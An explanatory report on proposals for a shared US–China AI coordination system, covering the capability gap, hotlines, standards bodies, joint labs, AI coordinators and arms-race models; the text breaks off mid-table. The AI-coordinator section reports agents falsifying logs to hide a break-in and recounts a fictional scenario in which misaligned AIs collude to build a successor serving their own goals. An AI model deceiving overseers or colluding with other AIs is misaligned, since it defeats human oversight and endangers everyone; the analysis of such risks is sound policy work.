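# Joining a shared AI coordination system to ease great-power tensions: incentives, integration and sovereignty

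## The AI rivalry between great powers and the idea of a shared system

A central AI coordination system is a body or technical system through which several states jointly develop, oversee or allocate advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers, officials and some AI companies have proposed such systems in many forms, usually with the United States and China in mind, since companies in those two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks where AI is developed, puts the two far ahead of all other countries. Proponents hope that rivals who share a system would have less reason to fear each other. Whether they are right depends on why a state would choose to join, which powers it would give up and to whom, and whether joining would calm the rivalry at all.

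### What goes into frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2025 may be ordinary a year later. Most frontier models today grew out of large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions and write software. Increasingly, they also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human guidance.

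An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights. In training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the next prediction. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights contain what the model has learned. One model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025 has 235 billion weights, according to the database of Epoch AI, an American research institute. At one byte each, they take up 235 gigabytes, so a person can carry the product of months of work in a data centre out of the building on a portable drive.

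Whoever holds a model's weights controls the model. Anthropic and OpenAI, the leading American developers, offer closed models, keeping the weights on servers they control and selling only the answers. Most Chinese developers make their best models open-weight, which means anyone may download, alter and run them. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, prepared its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it tested American models through the companies' cloud services but downloaded the Chinese ones and ran them on its own servers. The assessment also warns that users who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can get round its safeguards. The distinction is basic to any sharing scheme because a state can later withdraw a partner's access to a closed model but cannot do so once it has handed over the weights.

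Training takes computing power, or "compute", which engineers count in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took about 24 times as many. These operations run on specialised chips that are hard to make. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also lacks enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. The United States makes roughly 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

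Many proposals for international control of AI begin with chips because they are bulky, scarce and countable. But AI progress also depends on algorithms and data. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that shook stock markets in January 2025, scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capability index, although its training took about a fifth as many operations. Better methods made up the difference. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects that a treaty limit on training compute would slow progress without stopping it, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

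Data and researchers are harder to weigh. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian disputes the view, common among American commentators, that China has an advantage in both. Companies in both countries first train their models on largely the same web text, only about 1.1 per cent of which is in Chinese. They then refine the models on specialised exercises, a stage that takes a growing share of the work and in which China's data industry is still young. By 80,000 Hours' count, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, but many of them work in America. Qian notes that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

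### Who leads, and by how much

As of December 2026, the United States leads China in AI. Finke assumes a lead of about seven months, which matches Epoch AI's average since 2023. Over that period, the gap ranged from four to fourteen months, and every frontier model was American. Analysts measure the gap by checking when an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese model.

Newer estimates stay close to that average. 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months in late 2026, based on dozens of tests. Government testers got similar results earlier in the year. In May, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July, it judged GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, to be about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading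 Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

Other measures suggest that the US lead is very small. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as effectively closed because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found a difference of 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. But only three of the top fifteen models on that list were Chinese, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

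The gaps measured in percentage points and in months conflict less than they seem to. A difference in percentage points shrinks when a test is easy enough for every good model to score near the top, and developers can tune models to public tests. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a public set of school-competition mathematics problems, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 91.4 against 95.5 on a public science test. On a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, the scores were 41.7 and 78.0. The gap in months is therefore the better guide to the distance between the two countries, at least on hard tasks.

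The gap between American and Chinese models appears to have grown in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, and suggests that the lag could reach nine months. That figure deserves some caution because it is a projection and the firm had just changed its method. The article also treats a gap of six to seven months as general, although Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it only for hacking and related skills. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world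 in July to ninth by mid-September. Six to nine months is a reasonable range for the lag, with seven as the working figure.

The gap is surprisingly small, given that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. On compute alone, 80,000 Hours reports, researchers would expect China to be some 13 months behind. Much of the difference between that estimate and the actual gap comes from distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities this way, though several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to it. Chinese firms also rent American chips in data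 centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model there and fly home with it.

So China depends heavily on US chips and models, and the US can restrict access to both. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented computing power in November. A Chinese government weighing whether to join a shared system will compare the offer with what its companies can already buy, rent or copy.

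### Why governments treat the lead as a security matter

The most concrete reason is hacking. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a Chinese model, attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. A month earlier, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

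Chinese officials have the same worry about American models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT in a September article as examples of systems that make software flaws easier to find and weaponize, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). Chen also listed dangers that get less attention in the American debate, including threats to political and ideological security.

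The larger fear behind the hacking is that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents several views on this question. In it, the political scientist James Fearon thinks such a strike very unlikely to work, because nobody could rehearse it under real conditions and the defender could add decoys, move its forces at random or disconnect its systems from any network. He worries more that AGI would put biological and chemical weapons within reach of small groups, which would threaten both Beijing and Washington. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that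 thinks its rival is close to a disarming strike may attack first, even if it is wrong.

Fearon's argument seems stronger on the technical question, but it does little to solve the problem because neither government can see inside the other's laboratories. A shared system would have to address both governments' beliefs as much as their capabilities.

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the norms that govern it, and it urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells frontier models that compete with Chinese ones, but many people in Washington hold the same view without such an interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts.

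Some Americans want a lead for the opposite purpose, to have room to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow their own development only as far as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and got no clear answer, only the implication that "the larger, the better". In Qian's account, the obstacle is partly psychological, because people in Washington take each Chinese success, whether in electricity supply or in cheap open-weight models, as proof that the lead is not yet safe. Qian may underrate the officials' reasons, since a lead of seven months is short by the standards of most military technology. Still, if no lead is ever enough, a wider one will not by itself make the leading country more willing to share.

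### The idea of common control

Proposals to put a dangerous technology under common control are older than AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The more modest International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that no material goes to weapons. Finke considers even this much control by an international body unprecedented for a voluntary agreement, and attributes it to a widely shared belief that nuclear war would be unacceptable. It is not yet clear whether governments hold an equally strong belief about AI.

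Calls for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, spread in 2023. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the agency, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke in favour of the idea in June. Others called for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. An IAEA for AI would check what states do in their own facilities, while a CERN for AI would give them a shared facility.

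Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds another model, Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The series argues that AGI will probably serve commercial purposes more than scientific or military ones, which makes a commercial venture among states a closer parallel than CERN or the Manhattan Project. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have a say over a small number of decisions. It is easier to imagine Washington accepting this than a project among equals. But the project would be under American leadership, and one note in the series prefers a coalition of democratic governments, which would exclude China and so could leave the rivalry between the two powers unaddressed.

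The idea reached heads of government in September 2026, when the leaders of some twenty countries issued a joint call. No central AI coordination system yet binds both the United States and China, so the evidence on what one would do is indirect. It comes from formal models, draft treaties, older international bodies and states' first moves.

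## What a central AI coordination system could be

Proposals for a central AI coordination system range from a telephone line between two ministries, which would cost almost nothing, to a laboratory with the sole right to build the most capable AI, which would be one of the most powerful institutions in history. A government could gladly accept one proposal and see another as surrendering its sovereignty.

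The proposals differ in what the system does, who owns it and what it can compel members to do. They fall into four kinds: a channel for talks and warnings, a body that sets standards and certifies or inspects, a joint developer of AI, and an AI system that does the coordinating itself.

### A channel for talks and warnings

The United States and China have the beginnings of a channel for discussing AI. Early talks in Geneva in May 2024 suffered from mismatched delegations. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*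 (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue".

The channel could carry warnings about a rogue AI agent anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Either government could also use it to explain that one of its autonomous systems had done something that looked like an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank during a botched test, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and have to guess whether Washington had ordered it. A quick message from Washington would give them a reason to wait before striking back, even though it would not prove American innocence.

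The example is plausible. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would have any incident involving nuclear command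 systems reported quickly to the two leaders.

Most of this is still undecided. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Leaders can announce a channel quickly, but they need agencies to evaluate models, set thresholds and act on warnings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without those agencies, leaders get "a channel rather than a process".

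A channel belongs only to the governments at either end, and it can't compel either of them, because each decides what to send. It barely meets the definition of a coordination system. It would come closer if the talks changed how the two countries handle their models. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If so, the more ambitious designs will have to wait until relations improve or a crisis changes what both governments want.

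### A body that sets standards and certifies or inspects

An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can refer violations to the UN Security Council, would put foreign inspectors inside OpenAI or DeepSeek. The inspectors might learn methods that the United States and China want to keep from each other.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to avoid this problem. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions (states and their regulators) and leave the regulators to inspect companies. The plan is modelled on civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines but does not ground aircraft. Other states enforce its standards. The US aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and China accepts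 foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the standards.

The organization and national regulators would first agree on minimum standards for AI, which each member would write into its own law. Trager and colleagues sketch a law with three licences. Developers would need the first for any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations. Companies that do large-scale training would need the second, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third. Data-centre operators would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and report customers who train frontier models. The threshold for models is only a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so regulators would have to raise it, as the plan allows.

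The organization would then check whether a state has the required laws and can enforce them. Small states that cannot afford an expert regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies.

Members would bar imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and they could also refuse to sell AI chips to such jurisdictions. A state that wanted to sell AI products abroad would therefore have a strong reason to seek certification, even though nobody could order it to.

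Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the punisher too, so each state would prefer to leave it to others. To address this, Trager and colleagues propose making the trade bans a condition of certification. The bans would then apply automatically, and a government would have to make a political effort to avoid enforcing them. Founding members would need more political will at the start, however, and if one very large market left, others might follow.

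Who would control the organization is an open question. Trager and colleagues consider making it a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership with private companies. They suggest that its board might reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for states advanced in nuclear technology. This rule would give the United States and China seats for as long as they lead in AI.

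The import ban looks weaker today than it did in 2023. Programmers now write much of the world's software with AI, and anyone can download an open-weight model, so a customs officer would have little hope of finding out which model had helped to design a product. Trager and colleagues themselves acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban on chip exports seems more practical, but it works mainly when the United States uses it against China.

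The plan also leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services, because the researchers expected military arms control to be slow and difficult. This omission makes the plan easier to accept, but certification would do little to ease fears of a disarming strike because it would not cover the systems each side fears most.

### A joint developer of AI

A joint developer would build advanced AI on behalf of its members. In the strongest version, no one else would be allowed to build it. Many scholars and officials wanted such a monopoly for atomic energy in the 1940s, and Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think the idea is worth reconsidering. They find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is discouraging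 for any plan that only limits AI. Monitoring would also be less intrusive under a monopoly, presumably because inspectors would only have to find forbidden projects, not judge what goes on inside permitted ones. However, a monopoly might erode national sovereignty.

The most detailed plan for a monopoly is "Intelsat for AGI", from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project's founding members would be the Five Eyes countries and four states essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders 15 per cent between them. The project would set aside 10 per cent for all countries that keep its rules, including non-members. It would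 sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to later members, including companies, although only states would vote.

The members would pay one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development under contract. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The aim is to get far enough ahead of everyone else that the project could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken.

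That lead depends on a ban in the note's draft treaty. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice what Grok 4 took, without the project's approval. They would also have to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Non-members that stayed below the threshold and attacked no member would count as "in good standing" and could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and collect a share of the profits. Any other country would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

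China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make it easier for China to join. The project is meant to slow down when necessary and to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A majority American stake is in tension with that second aim, though the most important decisions would need broader consent. The note describes itself as work in progress, says many of its details are probably wrong, and raises concerns about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

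In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, propose making the two rivals equal partners. They rule out disarmament because a state that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools. Instead, they look for a way to let both countries have the technology at the same time. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so whichever country was ahead could bring the other level by handing over its model. But neither could trust the other to hand over its best one.

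The proposed system is a joint laboratory that would also be the best in the world. It would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment into it. The lab would train one base model and then refine it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a state that can run only a few copies.

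The equal split would be very hard to achieve. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts American AI computing power in October 2025 at nearly five times China's. An equal split of all computing power in both countries would therefore require America to hand over about 40 per cent of what it has or wait for China to catch up. American policy is moving in the opposite direction. Washington has tightened its chip rules again, and Bessent insists that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

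The lab also doesn't fully solve the problem of trust. Goldstein and Salib argue that both countries can feel secure as long as the joint lab stays at the frontier. But one government could build something better in secret, and its partner would have no way of knowing that the joint lab had fallen behind. The plan has no ban on outside training like the one in Intelsat for AGI, and it probably needs one.

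Some joint developers would leave out both great powers. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is for what they call bridge powers, countries with considerable talent, data and computing power but too little of each to build frontier AI alone. These countries would fall behind without American or Chinese models, but if they rely on them, the supplier can copy their data or cut them off.

Under the blueprint, such countries would share the cost of a few core research sites and connect them to computing centres across the member states. They would also pool the expensive work of cleaning and labelling data. Members could contribute money, computing power or staff, and would receive licences to the resulting models in return. A small leadership would run the project day to day so that not every decision needed a long negotiation. The blueprint does not prescribe a list of members or a voting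 system.

The project would need a daunting but not absurd amount of money and computing power. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about half a billion in 2025, and that the chips and equipment for a leading computing cluster will cost more than $20 billion. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, against 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. The European Union plans five large centres with at least 100,000 chips each. Most of those chips would come from American companies, so the project would at first rely on the kind of foreign supplier it is meant to make unnecessary.

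Abecassis and colleagues also hope to bring researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes anyone born elsewhere, even someone who has spent a whole career in California.

A bridge-power project could give its members more influence over both great powers. But it would give Washington and Beijing nothing to share, and it might add a third competitor to the AI race.

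### An AI system as coordinator

In the most speculative kind of system, an AI does part of the coordination. The AI could mediate while states negotiate an agreement, monitor whether they keep it, or carry out its terms.

Monitoring is the most modest of these jobs. Two rivals may want to check that each is keeping a promise without revealing their secrets to each other, which would normally require a third party they both trust. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI model could fill that role. Both sides would inspect the model and the sealed environment it runs in. The model would process the confidential material, give an answer in a form agreed in advance and retain none of it. Under an AI treaty, such a model might check a laboratory's training records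 and report only whether they showed a forbidden training run.

AI mediation has some experimental support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine on groups of people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. The system used each person's opinion to draft statements that the whole group might accept, then revised the most promising one in response to the group's criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. This advantage is real but small, and the participants had little to lose, whereas diplomats conceal what they would settle for and answer to governments that may reject the result.

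An AI that carries out a bargain would have far more power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI could make an agreement extraordinarily durable. States could write their terms into AI systems, keep many copies to guard against tampering, and let the systems interpret and enforce the terms long after the signatories had died. This would appeal to rivals who doubt each other's promises, because the systems would keep enforcing the deal even if a newly elected leader regretted it. But a bad agreement or a faulty system would be just as durable.

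*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how such a system could go wrong. In the darker of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems are both misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. They negotiate peace between their governments and offer to design a common successor, Consensus-1, to uphold it. The AIs design Consensus-1 to serve their own goals, while both governments believe it will serve their countries. It eventually kills nearly everyone.

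The story is a thought experiment, not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it shows a weakness in the idea of a neutral machine. American and Chinese experts would each search a shared system for signs that it favoured the other country. A system that favoured neither could pass both searches and still be dangerous to both countries. Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI has a similar gap. It would forbid an AI that is loyal to any single country or person, but this does not guarantee that the AI will be loyal to the members as a group.

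AI agents have already tried to mislead the people who oversee them. VOA reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An AI treaty monitor that falsified logs would be worse than no monitor, because both governments would have stopped checking compliance themselves.

One precaution is to let the AI advise officials but leave the decisions to them. It could draft a compromise or flag a suspicious data centre. This helps most when officials have time to check the advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Negotiators in a crisis would be tempted to do the same.

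Alternatively, each government could run its own copy of the system on its own computers and compare the results, rather like the two versions of the model in Goldstein and Salib's laboratory. A difference could reveal that one side had tampered with its copy. But both copies would inherit any flaw in the base model, so they would agree even when wrong. Independently built systems would be less likely to share a flaw. They would still offer incomplete protection against AIs that can bargain with each other, since the two AIs that design Consensus-1 in the story come from rival countries.

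Human sign-off would require a person to approve any consequential act. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi accepted a version of this rule for military decisions when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The agreement concerns each country's own forces, and VOA notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. A shared system could still adopt the same rule, but it would protect people only to the extent that the person signing understands what the system proposes.

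Limiting the AI's job seems the best protection. A monitor that answers one fixed question, remembers nothing and controls nothing can do limited harm even if it is misaligned, and human inspectors can test some of its answers. An AI with the authority to enforce a treaty between nuclear powers would need more trust than anyone yet knows how to establish.

### Alliances, treaties and world government

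A coordination system differs from an alliance, in which states promise to help each other against outsiders. Allies need not share any AI, and a system for rivals would have to include the state that an alliance is meant to resist. Intelsat for AGI is a borderline case, since its founders are all American allies or partners and China would join, if at all, on terms others had written.

A bilateral treaty is a set of promises between two states. The New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, but each country kept and ran its own arsenal. A treaty can create a coordination system, such as a joint US–Chinese laboratory, but the treaty itself is not the system. Two governments can also start a modest system without a treaty, as the incident channel shows.

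Every design here deals only with AI, and only with states that take part or trade with those that do. A world government would have general authority over all states, with power to make laws on taxes, borders and war. The distinction is clear for a channel or a standards body, but it could become less clear for a joint developer with a monopoly, because whoever controlled the only superintelligence might come to control much more than AI.

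A central AI coordination system could divide its work among several organisations. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a set of overlapping bodies with different members and no common head, similar to the institutions that now deal with climate change. States can start building such a system without a comprehensive treaty and can choose different partners for each task. However, a dissatisfied power can also move to a body that suits it better or found its own, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to bring two rivals into the same one.

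| Kind of system | What it does | Who owns it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for talks and warnings | Passes on alerts and lets officials compare methods | No separate owner; each government runs its own end | Nothing |
| Standards body | Sets minimum rules, then certifies states or inspects sites | Member states, perhaps with companies and civil groups on the board | Little directly; members can refuse trade |
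| Joint developer | Builds AI and shares out access, profits or computing power | Member states, sometimes with private investors | Its members' compliance, including a ban on rival training if the treaty contains one |
| AI coordinator | Monitors, mediates or carries out an agreement | The states that build and run it, jointly or in separate copies | Nothing if it only advises; potentially a great deal if it enforces |

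## Arms races: what joining would have to change

In an arms race, each rival speeds up or cuts safety because it fears that the other will get ahead. Ordinary commercial competition can be just as fierce, but companies compete in the hope of profit. A state that learned its rival had stopped, and believed it, could slow down too, whereas a phone maker whose main competitor stopped developing phones would welcome the news and keep selling its own. AI development has elements of both. OpenAI and DeepSeek would compete for customers even if their governments were close allies, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not by itself change that.

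The fear often grows out of what political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. Advanced AI can also be used for both defense and attack. A model that finds flaws in American banks' software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in the software of Chinese banks.

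Leaders often overlook their own part in an arms race. They know they mean no harm, so they read a rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. In 1949 a US senator compared the new NATO treaty to a law against burglary, which should worry only burglars, and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed. Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s understood the security dilemma so well that they took Hitler for an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

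The case for joining a central AI coordination system is that rivals race because they are afraid, and the race increases a danger they both face. Membership would remove the fear, so the members would slow down. This argument could fail at any of these steps.

### Whether fear drives the rivalry

Many American politicians talk as if the country were in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has since said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

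There is less evidence that China is racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese leaders, at least in public, do not act as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and his coauthors quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources. Technology companies, which have a commercial interest, do much of the lobbying. Even the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing. It has at times loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

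China may also prefer to come second. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing could let the Americans do the pioneering work and then try to put the technology to better use. This would fit Chinese developers' heavy use of distillation. A follower of this kind has little reason to want the leader to stop, and it would not join a shared system for the promise of calm.

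Public restraint is weak evidence, however, because a government that was racing in secret would also keep quiet. A race can also begin because one side believes there is one. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a line, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could likewise push China into one.

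Fear therefore explains much of American policy, but we don't know how much of Chinese policy it explains. If China is not yet racing, an early agreement would have less to undo. But insofar as the rivalry is commercial, reassuring the two governments will not slow it, so the system would have to restrain the companies directly.

### How a race raises the danger

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race to superintelligence: a state may be overtaken, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI altogether. The first two are familiar from older arms races, but the third is unusual because the winner would suffer as much as the loser.

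A race makes this third outcome more likely because building powerful AI is quicker without careful safety work. It also leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to learn from each other's mistakes. The industry shows signs of this. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Companies that had once held back new models for many months were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change. His examples also come mainly from Western companies competing with each other, and an agreement with China would leave that pressure in place.

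*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the basic idea into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore win by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions. The larger *μ* is, the more capability matters and the less a team gains by skipping precautions.

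Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind which team succeeds when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n* if there are *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

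*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. With five teams at full enmity, the risk is 80 per cent. The figures are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity on such a scale, but they show how strongly the danger depends on a few conditions.

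### What a shared system could alter

A shared system could reduce the number of teams or the enmity between them. A joint developer would reduce the number of teams by merging rival projects. Any arrangement that gave each state a stake in the other's success would reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues mention shared technology and common aims as ways to do this. A standards body could instead set a minimum level of safety that the teams would not choose by themselves. Diplomats can do little about the relative importance of skill, *μ*, because it depends mostly on the technology.

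Merging two teams helps less when many others remain. Going from five teams to four at full enmity lowers the risk only from 80 to 75 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Most could not have competed with the leading laboratories, but a merger between an American and a Chinese company would still not end the race if several strong competitors stayed outside.

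The model's most surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. For two teams, with *μ* equal to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
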